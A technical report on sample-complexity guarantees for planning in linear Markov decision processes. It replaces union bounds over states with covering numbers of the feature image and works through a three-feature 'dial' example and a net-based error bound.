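# Finite-sample guarantees for approximate planning in linear Markov decision processes: covering numbers in place of union bounds over continuous state spaces

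## Background: planning from samples when states cannot be counted

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a random next state, whose distribution depends only on the current state and action. Planning in an MDP means computing a rule for picking actions that earns a high total reward. If the transition probabilities are known exactly, planning requires only computation. In reinforcement learning, which studies how to act well using data, these probabilities are usually unknown, so a planner must use sampled transitions instead. This is called approximate planning, and a finite-sample guarantee for it is a theorem about how many samples suffice for a plan of a given quality.

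Proofs of such theorems generally need the planner's estimates to be accurate at every state at once. Two textbook inequalities are enough to show this for a finite list of states, but not for a continuum, such as all the positions of a robot arm. A replacement exists for linear MDPs because a vector of d known numbers captures everything about a state and an action that matters for planning.

### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

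Here x denotes a state, a denotes an action, and P(B|x,a) is the probability that the next state falls in the set B after action a in state x. The set of actions is finite, but the set of states may be infinite. The reward r(x,a) lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives weight γᵗ to a reward t steps ahead, so the total discounted reward is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This bound is called the effective horizon, and it equals 10 when γ = 0.9. Some papers instead use episodes of a fixed number of steps H without discounting, and H then takes the place of 1/(1−γ).

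A policy π is a rule that assigns an action π(x) to every state x. Its value function V^π(x) is the expected total discounted reward of an agent that starts in x and follows π. Its Q-function Q^π(x,a) is the same expectation for an agent that takes action a first, whatever π recommends, and follows π from then on. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

Q^π(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ ∫ V^π(y) P(dy|x,a), with V^π(x) = Q^π(x,π(x)).

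The integral is the average of V^π over the random next state y, which is a weighted sum when there are finitely many states. For any function V of the state, (PV)(x,a) denotes the same average with V in place of V^π.

The optimal value V⋆(x) is the largest value that any policy attains from x. One deterministic policy attains it from all states simultaneously, and the corresponding Q-function Q⋆ solves the Bellman optimality equation:

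Q⋆(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ ∫ max_b Q⋆(y,b) P(dy|x,a).

A policy is greedy with respect to a function Q if in every state it picks an action with the largest Q(x,a). The greedy policy for Q⋆ is optimal, so Q⋆, or a close approximation to it, is enough for planning.

When P is known, value iteration finds Q⋆ by starting from any bounded function and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the optimality equation. Each round multiplies the worst-case error by at most γ, because neither taking a maximum nor averaging can enlarge the largest gap between two functions, and the discount then multiplies that gap by γ. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is therefore about 1/(1−γ) times a logarithm, whatever the number of states. The statistical difficulty lies in the averages (PV)(x,a),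 which a planner must estimate when P is unknown.

### The generative model and what a guarantee states

A generative model is a simulator that takes any state x and action a and returns one random next state drawn from P(·|x,a), independently of all earlier draws. Simulators for driving, robotics and video games come close to this. An agent in the real environment observes only the states its own actions lead to, so it has to explore. A planner with a generative model can sample any state-action pair, so only the estimation problem remains. Most of the theory below assumes a generative model and known rewards.

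A finite-sample guarantee involves a number of samples n, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. It has the following form: if n is at least some explicit function of ε, δ and the size of the problem, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planner's policy π̂ satisfies

V^π̂(x) ≥ V⋆(x) − ε for every state x.

Yang and Wang (2019), in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, call a policy with this property ε-optimal. The probability is over the simulator's draws, and δ cannot be zero because a run of unrepresentative draws is always possible. The inequality must hold from every starting state, not just on average. An asymptotic theorem guarantees convergence as the number of samples n grows without limit, but gives no information about the error at any particular n.

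For finite MDPs the theory is close to complete. In an MDP with S states and A actions, the simplest planner draws n next states for each of the SA state-action pairs, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and plans in the resulting empirical MDP. The sharpest theorem in Chen and colleagues' monograph shows that the output is ε-optimal with probability 1 − δ once n is of order 1/((1−γ)³ε²), up to a logarithmic factor in S, A and 1/δ. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 100,000 draws per pair, before constants and logarithms. The total number of draws is of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²), and no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

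The same monograph notes that a fixed policy on S states has a transition matrix with about S² unknown entries, yet a number of samples proportional to S is enough to estimate its value function. The planner needs to estimate only the averages of a few particular functions under the transition law, which is much easier than estimating the law itself. This becomes more important when there are infinitely many states.

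### The finite case: Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Fix one pair (x,a) and one function V with values between 0 and M, chosen before any sampling. Draw next states y₁, …, yₙ from the simulator at (x,a). The natural estimate of (PV)(x,a) is the sample mean of V(y₁), …, V(yₙ), and Hoeffding's inequality limits its error:

Pr( |sample mean − (PV)(x,a)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/M²).

Halving the error t takes four times as many samples. Reducing the failure probability takes far fewer additional samples, because n depends on it only through its logarithm.

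This covers a single pair. To cover all SA pairs, use the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of N events is at most the sum of their N chances. The events here are the failures, one for each pair, and their chances add up to at most 2SA exp(−2nt²/M²). Setting this total equal to δ and solving for t gives a statement about every pair at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, all SA sample means lie within

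t = M √( log(2SA/δ) / (2n) )

of their targets. The union bound needs no independence between the events, and nothing about how states resemble one another.

Making the bound hold for all pairs at once adds a log(SA) term under the square root. With M = 10, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, one pair needs about 26,500 draws, a thousand pairs need about 61,000 each, and a million pairs need about 95,600 each. The number of draws per pair grows slowly with the number of pairs, but the total grows quickly because the planner must sample every pair.

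The same approach works for several functions V. Chen and colleagues state the inequality for a finite set of functions, whose size is included in the count inside the logarithm. They require the set to be independent of the samples. Value iteration on estimated probabilities violates this condition because it computes its functions from the same samples it then averages them over, so a complete proof has to deal with this dependence separately.

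### Why a continuum of states breaks the argument

Jamieson's University of Washington lecture slides, *Linear Function Approximation*, put the number of possible Atari game frames at around 10 to the power 60,000. The logarithm of that number is about 138,000, so the union bound still gives a finite, though very large, sample size per pair. But there are far too many pairs to sample each one even once, so the method already fails when the state space is finite but very large.

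The union bound gives no useful guarantee over a continuum of states. If every state has the same positive bound on its failure probability, the sum over infinitely many states is infinite. Giving the states unequal shares of δ does not help either. A countable list of states can receive shares δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, but the error allowed at later states then grows until it exceeds M and the bound is trivial. For the points of an interval, no choice of positive shares sums to δ, because any uncountable collection of positive numbers has an infinite sum.

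Without further assumptions, even a sharper inequality than the union bound cannot guarantee uniform accuracy over a continuum of states, because some estimates may be certain to fail. Suppose that the estimates at infinitely many states come from independent draws, and that each has a chance of at least p > 0 of missing its target by at least t. The chance that the first N all succeed is at most (1−p)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows, so with probability one the estimate at some state is wrong by at least t. A uniform guarantee therefore needs an assumption that relates the errors at different states.

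One possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that nearby states have nearly the same rewards and transitions. A fine grid of states can then stand for all of them. But at a fixed spacing, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, so a grid is already impractical for a robot with twenty joint angles. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that the known sample sizes for smooth MDPs are also exponential in the dimension in the worst case. Linearity is a different assumption that relates states to one another without using the distances between them.

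### The linear MDP

Suppose that the planner knows a feature map φ, which assigns to each pair (x,a) a vector φ(x,a) of d real numbers. Jin and colleagues call an MDP linear with respect to φ if there are a vector θ in d dimensions and d signed measures μ = (μ₁, …, μ_d) on the state space such that, for every pair (x,a) and every measurable set B of states,

P(B|x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), μ(B)⟩ and r(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩.

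The brackets denote the inner product, which for the transitions is φ₁μ₁(B) + … + φ_dμ_d(B). A signed measure assigns a number to each set, as a probability distribution does, but the number may be negative and the total need not be 1. The definition also limits the sizes of φ, μ and θ, and these limits set the scale of later bounds. The original version is for episodes of H steps and lets μ and θ change from step to step. This report uses the version for discounted problems, where μ and θ stay the same.

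The planner knows φ but not μ, and each of μ's d components can be any measure on an infinite state space. Jin and colleagues conclude that no finite number of samples can determine the full transition law in total variation distance. As in the finite case, the planner does not need the full law. Linearity restricts how the transition law varies from one state-action pair to another. Two pairs with the same feature vector have the same reward and the same distribution over next states, however far apart their states are.

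The definition also restricts the features. Since P(·|x,a) is a probability distribution, ⟨φ(x,a), μ(B)⟩ is never negative and equals 1 when B is the whole state space. All feature vectors therefore lie in a common hyperplane, and some feature maps are not compatible with any linear MDP.

Every finite MDP is trivially linear with d = SA, since each state-action pair can have its own coordinate, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. This doesn't reduce the size of the problem, but it shows that the linear theory contains the finite one. In a more useful case, the features are non-negative and sum to 1, and each μᵢ is a probability distribution. The next state is then drawn from a mixture of d fixed distributions, and the state and action determine only the mixing weights.

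The main consequence is that every policy's Q-function is linear in φ. The proof takes three lines. Start from the Bellman equation, substitute the definition, and move the feature vector, which does not depend on the next state y, out of the integral:

Q^π(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ ∫ V^π(y) P(dy|x,a)

= ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩ + γ ∫ V^π(y) ⟨φ(x,a), μ(dy)⟩

= ⟨φ(x,a), w^π⟩, where w^π = θ + γ ∫ V^π(y) μ(dy).

The integral is finite because V^π lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The argument holds for any measurable policy, however irregularly the policy and V^π vary with the state, because integrating V^π over the next state leaves only d numbers.

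The middle step works for any bounded function V, not only for value functions. Jamieson calls this the "universal linearity" lemma in *Linear MDPs and Online RL*: for any such V, (PV)(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩ for some vector w. Jamieson ranks the linear MDP assumption as the strongest of three. The weakest is that Q⋆ alone is linear in φ, and the intermediate one, Bellman completeness, is that one round of value iteration turns linear functions into linear functions. Whether a given set of features satisfies the linear MDP assumption depends on the environment and cannot be settled by proof.

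Under linearity, the planner has to estimate one unknown d-dimensional vector for a given V, rather than a separate average for each of uncountably many state-action pairs. Samples at a few pairs carry information about all the others. Theorists studying linear MDPs try to determine whether d can then replace SA in the sample size.

### Where the model comes from

Linear approximation of value functions is older than the linear MDP. Bradtke and Barto (1996), in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a least-squares method for learning value functions and proved that it converges with probability one when the approximating function is linear in its adjustable parameters. Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, studied continuous state spaces, where a table of Q-values would need infinitely many entries, and learned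 a finite parameter vector instead. Their algorithm also converges with probability one, under conditions on the features and on the long-run behaviour of the process. The function it converges to differs from Q⋆ by at most 1/(1−γ) times the error of a certain projection of Q⋆ onto the linear functions.

Jin and colleagues cite both papers as sources of the linear MDP, though Melo and Ribeiro's paper, at least, is less closely related than the citation suggests. Their convergence theorem uses a linear approximation but allows a general transition law, so Q⋆ may lie outside the span of the features, and some error can remain however much data is collected. Both papers' convergence results are also asymptotic.

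Yang and Wang assumed that the transition law is linear in the features. They worked with a finite but arbitrarily large state set and a generative model. They assumed nothing about the reward, so Q-functions in their setting are linear combinations of the features and the reward function. Under an additional condition on the features, their algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy using a total of order d/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of the same order shows that this is nearly optimal. The formula is the same as in the finite case, with d in place of SA. Jin and colleagues allowed state spaces of any size, assumed that the reward is linear too, and removed the generative model, so their agent has to explore.

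### A running example: the dial

A small example makes these objects concrete. Picture a dial whose position x can be any number from 0 to 1. Action 0 turns it down to u = x/2. Action 1 turns it up to u = (1+x)/2, halfway between its present position and the top. The agent collects the reward u². The dial then jumps to a random new position y, with density

p(y|u) = (1−u)² · 3(1−y)² + 2u(1−u) · 6y(1−y) + u² · 3y².

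This is a mixture of three fixed densities. The first, 3(1−y)², puts more weight on low positions and has mean 1/4. The second, 6y(1−y), is symmetric around 1/2. The third, 3y², puts more weight on high positions and has mean 3/4. The expected new position is 1/4 + u/2, so a higher setting gives a larger reward now and tends to leave the dial higher for the next step.

To verify that the dial is a linear MDP with d = 3, take

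φ(x,a) = ((1−u)², 2u(1−u), u²), with u = x/2 for a = 0 and u = (1+x)/2 for a = 1.

Let the three components of μ(B) be the integrals of 3(1−y)², 6y(1−y) and 3y² over B, and let θ = (0, 0, 1). Each of these densities is non-negative and integrates to 1 over [0, 1], and the three features are non-negative and sum to ((1−u)+u)² = 1. The mixture p(y|u) is therefore a probability density for every x and a, and its integral over B is ⟨φ(x,a), μ(B)⟩. The reward is ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩ = u². Both parts of the definition hold, and the state space [0, 1] is uncountable.

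Every policy's Q-function therefore has the form

Q^π(x,a) = w₁(1−u)² + 2w₂u(1−u) + w₃u²

for three numbers w₁, w₂ and w₃. Consider a policy that turns the dial up below 1/2 and down from 1/2 onwards. Its value function can jump at x = 1/2, where the action changes. Its Q-function is still a quadratic in u.

Since μ is known here, the example can be solved exactly and can serve as a yardstick for planners that do not know it. Set γ = 0.9 and take the policy that always chooses action 1. Its value at y is the quadratic above with u = (1+y)/2. Inserting this into the formula for w^π and carrying out the integrals turns the Bellman equation into three linear equations:

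w₁ = 0.9 (0.15w₁ + 0.45w₂ + 0.40w₃)

w₂ = 0.9 (0.075w₁ + 0.35w₂ + 0.575w₃)

w₃ = 1 + 0.9 (0.025w₁ + 0.20w₂ + 0.775w₃)

The coefficient 0.15, for instance, is the integral of 3(1−y)² · ((1−y)/2)² from 0 to 1. The solution is approximately w = (6.02, 6.23, 7.46). Because the three weights increase, the quadratic increases with u, and action 1 always produces the larger u. Always turning the dial up is therefore greedy with respect to its own Q-function, as the Bellman optimality equation requires, so this policy is optimal. The optimal value rises from about 6.49 at x = 0 to 7.46 at x = 1, below the upper bound of 10.

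A planner with only φ, the reward and a simulator has to estimate these weights from draws of y. The advantage of action 1 over action 0, Q⋆(x,1) − Q⋆(x,0), grows from about 0.46 at x = 0, its smallest value, to about 0.98 at x = 1. Acting greedily on an estimate of Q⋆ that is within 0.23 of the truth for every state and action therefore gives the optimal policy. If the estimate is only known to be this accurate on a grid of tested positions, the greedy policy may choose the wrong action between them, unless the error there can be bounded using the error at the tested positions.

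## Replacing states by feature vectors and counting the net

A planner for the dial can test its estimate at only finitely many positions, so it needs a bound on the error between them. In a linear MDP, the feature vectors provide this bound. The argument replaces the infinite set of states with a finite set of points in d dimensions, and the number of samples required depends on how many points are needed.

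### Why feature vectors can stand in for states

Fix a function V of the state. Under linearity, (PV)(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩ for some unknown vector w. Suppose the planner computes a vector ŵ from its samples and uses ⟨φ(x,a), ŵ⟩ as its estimate. The error at (x,a) is then ⟨φ(x,a), ŵ − w⟩, which depends on the state and action only through their feature vector. If two pairs have feature vectors v and v′, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gap between their errors:

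|⟨v, ŵ − w⟩ − ⟨v′, ŵ − w⟩| ≤ ‖v − v′‖ · ‖ŵ − w‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Now take a finite list of vectors such that every feature vector lies within distance η of the list. The error at any state and action is at most the largest error on the list plus η‖ŵ − w‖. A union bound can handle the list, and the distances between states play no part.

Those distances matter little in the dial example. Turning the dial down from x = 1 and turning it up from x = 0 both give u = 1/2, so both state-action pairs have the feature vector (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Any linear estimate therefore has the same error at both pairs, even though the two positions are as far apart as possible.

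Even in a linear MDP, the estimate itself has to be linear. Separate averages at each state would have independent errors, which rule out a uniform guarantee over a continuum of states. Regression avoids this by fitting a single weight vector to all the data. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) does this with regularised least squares.

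The set to cover is therefore the feature image, the set of all vectors φ(x,a). *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) makes this substitution for a planner that coordinates many agents. The finite version takes a union bound over states, and the version for uncountable state spaces takes it over a net of the feature image.

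### Nets, covering numbers and packing numbers

Let K be a bounded set of points in d-dimensional space. A net for K at resolution η is a finite subset of K that has a member within distance η of every point of K. The covering number N(K,η) is the size of the smallest such net, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, takes the logarithm to base 2 and shows that it is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a point of K to accuracy η. Natural logarithms are more convenient here because they match Hoeffding's inequality.

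Finding the smallest net directly is hard, so proofs usually go through packings. A set of points is η-separated if any two of them are more than η apart, and the packing number P(K,η) is the size of the largest η-separated subset of K. The two numbers bracket each other:

P(K,2η) ≤ N(K,η) ≤ P(K,η).

The right-hand inequality holds because a maximal η-separated subset of K is an η-net. If some point of K were more than η from every member, it could be added to the subset, contradicting maximality. The left-hand inequality holds because a ball of radius η cannot contain two points more than 2η apart, so each member of an η-net lies within η of at most one member of a 2η-separated set.

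The proof also shows how to build the net. We pick any point of K, then any point farther than η from it, then any point farther than η from both, and continue until no such point remains. When K is a feature image, the chosen points are feature vectors of actual state-action pairs.

Packing numbers also have the advantage of being monotone. If K ⊆ L, then P(K,η) ≤ P(L,η), because a separated subset of K is also a separated subset of L. Covering numbers can violate this when the net must lie inside the set. At resolution 1, the single point 0 covers the interval [−1, 1], but the subset {−1, 1} needs two points of its own. A careful proof therefore uses packing numbers to pass from the ball to the feature image.

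### Counting by volume

Comparing volumes gives upper and lower bounds on the size of the smallest net for the unit ball B in d dimensions. The proof uses only the fact that scaling a body by a factor s multiplies its volume by sᵈ.

Suppose that N balls of radius η cover B. Their total volume is N·ηᵈ·vol(B), which must be at least vol(B), so N ≥ (1/η)ᵈ.

For the upper bound, take an η-separated set of P points in B and draw a ball of radius η/2 around each. These small balls do not overlap, because a shared point would put two centres within η of each other. They may stick out of B, but they all fit into a ball of radius 1 + η/2. Hence P·(η/2)ᵈ ≤ (1 + η/2)ᵈ, which rearranges to P ≤ (1 + 2/η)ᵈ. Since the covering number is at most the packing number,

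(1/η)ᵈ ≤ N(B,η) ≤ (1 + 2/η)ᵈ ≤ (3/η)ᵈ,

where the last step assumes η ≤ 1. For a ball of radius R the same argument gives (1 + 2R/η)ᵈ, the form that Jin and colleagues use.

With d = 3 and η = 0.01, the lower bound is 1 million points, the sharper upper bound 8.1 million and the simpler one 27 million. A union bound uses only the logarithms of these numbers, which are much closer together at 13.8, 15.9 and 17.1. Better constants are available for some sets. The textbook chapter *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* quotes a bound of (2/η)ᵈ for the surface of the ball, but this improvement barely changes a union bound.

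The number of points in the net grows exponentially with d, so its logarithm grows only in proportion to d. Making η ten times smaller adds about 2.3d to the logarithm, so a proof can use a very fine net with little effect on the bound.

### How small the feature image can be

Linear MDPs are usually normalised so that every feature vector lies in the unit ball, which means the metric entropy of the feature map's image is at most d·log(3/η). Anand and colleagues use this bound. It holds for every feature map whose vectors have length at most 1, but it may be very loose for a particular one.

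The volume bound is always somewhat loose, because the feature image of a linear MDP lies in a hyperplane, which has dimension d − 1. The hyperplane intersects the unit ball in a (d − 1)-dimensional ball of radius at most 1, so the exponent in the bound falls from d to d − 1. For the dial, the three features sum to 1, which defines a plane at distance 1/√3 from the origin. This plane cuts the ball in a disc of radius √(2/3), or about 0.82. At η = 0.01, applying the volume argument to areas in this disc gives a net of at most about 27,000 points.

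The dial's feature image is much smaller than the disc. Across the two actions, u takes every value from 0 to 1, so φ = ((1−u)², 2u(1−u), u²) traces a curve. The derivative of φ has length √(8(1 − 3u + 3u²)), which never exceeds √8 ≈ 2.83, so the curve is shorter than 2.83. Dividing the range of u into 142 equal intervals and taking the feature vector at each midpoint gives a net. Every u is within 1/284 of a midpoint, so every feature vector is within 2.83/284 < 0.01 of the net.

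| Set to cover, at η = 0.01 | Number of points that suffices | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Unit ball, by (3/η)³ | 27 million | 17.1 |
| Unit ball, by (1 + 2/η)³ | 8.1 million | 15.9 |
| Disc where the plane meets the ball | 27,000 | 10.2 |
| Curve of the dial's feature vectors | 142 | 5.0 |

The count of 142 is slightly higher than necessary. The curve is about 1.95 long, so 98 points spaced evenly along it are enough. At least 71 are necessary, because the ends of the curve lie √2 apart and each ball of radius 0.01 covers at most 0.02 of the line between them. The volume lower bound is useless for this set because a curve has no volume. Vershynin warns of the same problem for flat sets in general.

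The dial's net is small because its state is a single number. More generally, suppose the states fill a k-dimensional unit cube and, for each action, φ changes by at most L times the distance between states. For each action, φ then maps a grid with L√k/(2η) points along each axis, rounded up, to a net for that action's part of the image. The metric entropy is at most about k·log(L√k/(2η)) + log A, which can be far below d·log(3/η) when a few state variables determine many features. If φ varies too sharply for a useful L to exist, this bound doesn't help and the bound based on d is the one to use.

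Finite MDPs are the extreme case. With one coordinate per state-action pair, the feature image consists of SA unit vectors at distance √2 from one another. Its covering number is SA at every resolution below √2, so its metric entropy is log(SA), the same term that appears in the ordinary union bound. The ball formula gives SA·log(3/η) instead. For a million pairs at η = 0.01, the metric entropy is about 13.8, while the ball formula gives about 5.7 million.

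For the dial the difference is much smaller. In a Hoeffding-type bound, the number of samples is proportional to log(2N/δ) when the other quantities are fixed. With δ = 0.01, this factor is 10.3 for the curve's 142 points and 22.4 for the ball's 27 million, so covering the ball instead of the curve roughly doubles the sample size. Most authors would accept that for a simpler proof when there are three features, but they would have reason to estimate the covering number of the image itself if there were thousands of features and a handful of state variables.

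### A net in a proof and a grid in an algorithm

These nets appear only in the proof, which takes a union bound over their points, so the size of a net enters the guarantee only through its logarithm. The planner never has to construct a net or draw samples at its points.

An algorithm can also put a net to work directly. It divides the state space into cells, treats each cell as one state and samples at every one of them. The cost of this grid is its full size. Both costs appear in the optimal sample size for a finite MDP once its logarithmic factor is written out. According to *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), the total is of order

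SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²),

with upper and lower bounds that agree up to a constant factor. The number of pairs appears once as a multiplier and once inside a logarithm. If the S states are the cells of a grid, the multiplier is the expensive part.

A grid quickly becomes too large as the dimension grows. *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions* gives the example of a grid with spacing 0.01, which needs 100 points on the unit interval and 100⁵, or ten billion, in five dimensions. For the robot with twenty joint angles, even ten values per angle make 10²⁰ cells. A union bound over that many cells would add only ln(10²⁰) ≈ 46 to the bound's logarithmic term, but sampling them all is infeasible. The computation grows even faster. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts one sweep of value iteration on a grid of nᵈ states at about n²ᵈ operations per action,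 which here is 10⁴⁰.

Using the net only in the proof removes the number of states from the sample size, but not necessarily from the running time. Hong and Tewari describe an earlier algorithm for linear MDPs whose performance bound did not depend on the number of states. However, one step of that algorithm took the minimum of a value function over the entire state space. They replaced this with a minimum over the states the agent had visited and kept the same bound.

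### Discretising a smooth problem

Without a feature map, a planner can instead assume smoothness, usually a Lipschitz condition, and use a grid of states. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. In a Lipschitz MDP, the rewards and transition distributions satisfy this condition.

Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, give a recent bound of this type for problems with symmetries. An example of a symmetry is a rotation of a robot's whole workspace, commands included, that leaves the task unchanged. Their agent plays episodes of H steps, and they count the episodes in which its policy falls more than ε short of the optimum. Write S/G for the state space after merging all states that a symmetry carries into one another, and A/G for the action space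 treated in the same way. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the number of bad episodes is

H² · C · N(S/G,α) · N(A/G,α) / ε², with α proportional to ε/(H·L_V).

Here L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the value function, and C is the largest number of cells the agent can reach in one step from a given cell.

Replacing a state by the nearest grid point changes the value by at most about L_V·α, which adds up to at most about H·L_V·α over H steps. Choosing α so that this total is ε/2 leaves the other half of the allowed error ε for learning. The grid is now a finite MDP, so a known theorem for finite MDPs bounds the learning error.

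The covering numbers multiply the bound rather than appearing inside a logarithm. If S/G has dimension k, then N(S/G,α) grows like (H·L_V/ε)ᵏ. Halving ε multiplies this factor by 2ᵏ, on top of the fourfold increase from 1/ε², and C can grow as well. A finite symmetry group reduces the number of cells by at most a constant factor, while a continuous family of symmetries, such as rotations, can lower k. In experiments on a ring of N positions with N rotations, Mazouz and colleagues found almost no benefit from using symmetry at N = 5. The symmetry-aware learner needed 617 steps instead of 1,444 at N = 20, and 2,157 instead of 177,334 at N = 40. These ratios do not match the theory's factor of N, a mismatch one might expect because the theory gives a worst-case bound.

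The formula also seems to overstate the benefit of symmetry, because it merges states and actions separately, whereas a symmetry moves them together. Suppose a state consists of a direction and a lamp that is on or off, with a reward of 1 while the lamp is on. The action is also a direction, and the chance that the lamp lights depends in some unknown, smooth way on the angle between the two directions. Rotating both directions changes nothing, so S/G has two points and A/G has one. The formula therefore treats the problem as if it had only one action, with nothing to choose, yet the agent still has to find the best angle. The covering number of the merged state-action pairs is safe to use instead. In this example it is about 2·N(A,α), where A is the full circle of directions. This correction makes the bound larger, which strengthens the contrast with a logarithmic dependence.

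Could a cleverer method than a fixed grid escape the exponential? In the worst case it cannot. Yang, Ni and Wang (2019), in *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret*, studied deterministic systems, where one visit to a state-action pair reveals its outcome exactly. Their algorithm has no grid. It estimates the value at a new point from the nearest points already visited, with an optimistic allowance for the distance. Over K episodes of H steps, its total shortfall from the optimum, called regret, is of order

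H·L·(KH)^((d−1)/d),

where L measures smoothness and d is, in this formula only, the dimension of the state-action space. They prove a nearly matching lower bound.

The exponent follows from the volume argument. KH visited points can form a net of resolution no finer than about (KH)^(−1/d), and the error at a typical new point is L times that distance. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks like K^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many episodes, or about a million times when d = 20. Since these systems have no randomness, the episodes are needed only to visit every region. The relevant dimension is the intrinsic one, so when the states lie on a thin surface in a large space, the number of episodes needed depends on the dimension of the surface. When the value functions are linear in d known features, the same paper's regret bound is of order H·d and does not grow with the number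 of episodes.

Noise makes learning harder even with only one continuous variable. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-Time Episodic MDPs with Poisson Decision Epochs* (2026) considers an agent that acts at random moments and whose reward varies smoothly with clock time. The paper proves that regret over T episodes must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), even when the transitions are trivial. Using more time bins makes each bin more accurate but leaves fewer samples in it, and the exponent 2/3 comes from the best balance between these two effects.

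Linearity doesn't make high-dimensional problems easy in general, because the number of features may grow exponentially with the dimension. With twenty independent dials, each with its own pair of actions, the joint transition law is a product of twenty mixtures, and writing it in linear form takes 3²⁰ features, about 3.5 billion. The feature image is only twenty-dimensional, and its metric entropy at η = 0.01 is at most about 159, so a uniform bound over all states would require relatively few extra samples. But the planner would still have to estimate 3.5 billion weights for each function V.

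## Proving that one bound holds at every state

Given a finite net of the feature image, we can prove a guarantee for every state by bounding the error at all net points simultaneously and extending the bound to the feature vectors between them. The standard proof, about a page long, is correct, but for bounded noise vectors its bound is too large by a factor of about √d. A shorter argument that uses no net removes this factor.

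### The noise in a linear estimate

Fix a function V with values between 0 and 1, chosen before any sampling. The planner again estimates (PV)(x,a) = ⟨φ(x,a), w⟩ by ⟨φ(x,a), ŵ⟩.

In the simplest design, d state-action pairs have the coordinate vectors (1, 0, …, 0) to (0, …, 0, 1) as their feature vectors. The weight wᵢ is then the average of V over next states from the i-th pair. Drawing one next state from each pair gives an estimate of w whose error is a random vector Z with mean zero and coordinates between −1 and 1. The planner averages the estimates from n such rounds, so its error ŵ − w is Z̄, the average of n independent error vectors Z₁, …, Zₙ.

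The error at (x,a) is ⟨φ(x,a), Z̄⟩, so a guarantee for all states requires a bound on the largest |⟨v, Z̄⟩| over feature vectors v, which again have length at most 1. Anand and colleagues prove such a bound for any independent mean-zero vectors in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, however the coordinates within each vector depend on one another. If V can be as large as 1/(1−γ), every bound below grows by that factor.

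### From one net point to all feature vectors

Take a net of the feature image at resolution η, with N(η) points, and fix one of its points u. The absolute values of u's coordinates add up to at most √d times its length, so each ⟨u, Zᵢ⟩ lies between −√d and √d. Hoeffding's inequality for an interval of width 2√d gives

Pr( |⟨u, Z̄⟩| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/(2d)).

By the union bound, the chance of such an error at any of the N(η) net points is at most 2N(η) exp(−nt²/(2d)), which equals δ when

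t = √( 2d log(2N(η)/δ) / n ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every net point is below t. The rest of the proof involves no probability. For a feature vector v and a net point u within distance η of it, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the previous section becomes

|⟨v, Z̄⟩| ≤ |⟨u, Z̄⟩| + ‖v − u‖ · ‖Z̄‖ ≤ t + η√d,

because no vector in the cube is longer than √d. The step from finitely many points to uncountably many therefore adds η√d to the error but nothing to the failure probability.

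Anand and colleagues state the result with twice this remainder:

sup |⟨v, Z̄⟩| ≤ √( 2d log(2N(η)/δ) / n ) + 2η√d.

They double it to allow for negative inner products, which the absolute values in the proof already cover. Their statement is still true but slightly looser than necessary.

### Choosing the resolution

A finer net shrinks the remainder in proportion to η but raises the first term only slowly. With the ball's covering number, N(η) ≤ (3/η)ᵈ, the bound becomes

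√( 2d (d log(3/η) + log(2/δ)) / n ) + 2η√d.

For d = 10 features, n = 100,000 noise vectors and δ = 0.05, it takes these values:

| Resolution η | First term | Remainder 2η√d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.632 | 0.719 |
| 0.01 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.173 |
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.006 | 0.136 |
| 0.0001 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0.147 |

The best resolution here is about 0.0012, but finding it exactly would improve the bound only a little. The usual choice, η = 1/√n, needs no tuning and gives a bound of 0.140. The remainder is then 2√(d/n), and the first term is close to d√(log(9n)/n) when d is not too small. The whole bound is therefore of order d/√n, up to logarithms. Doubling the number of features requires about four times as many samples for the same error, but this quadratic dependence on d is unnecessary.

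### Bounding the length of the noise directly

The maximum of |⟨v, Z̄⟩| over the entire unit ball, rather than just the feature image, is the length ‖Z̄‖, attained by the unit vector v in the direction of Z̄. A bound on this one random number therefore bounds |⟨v, Z̄⟩| at every state, for every feature map whose vectors have length at most 1.

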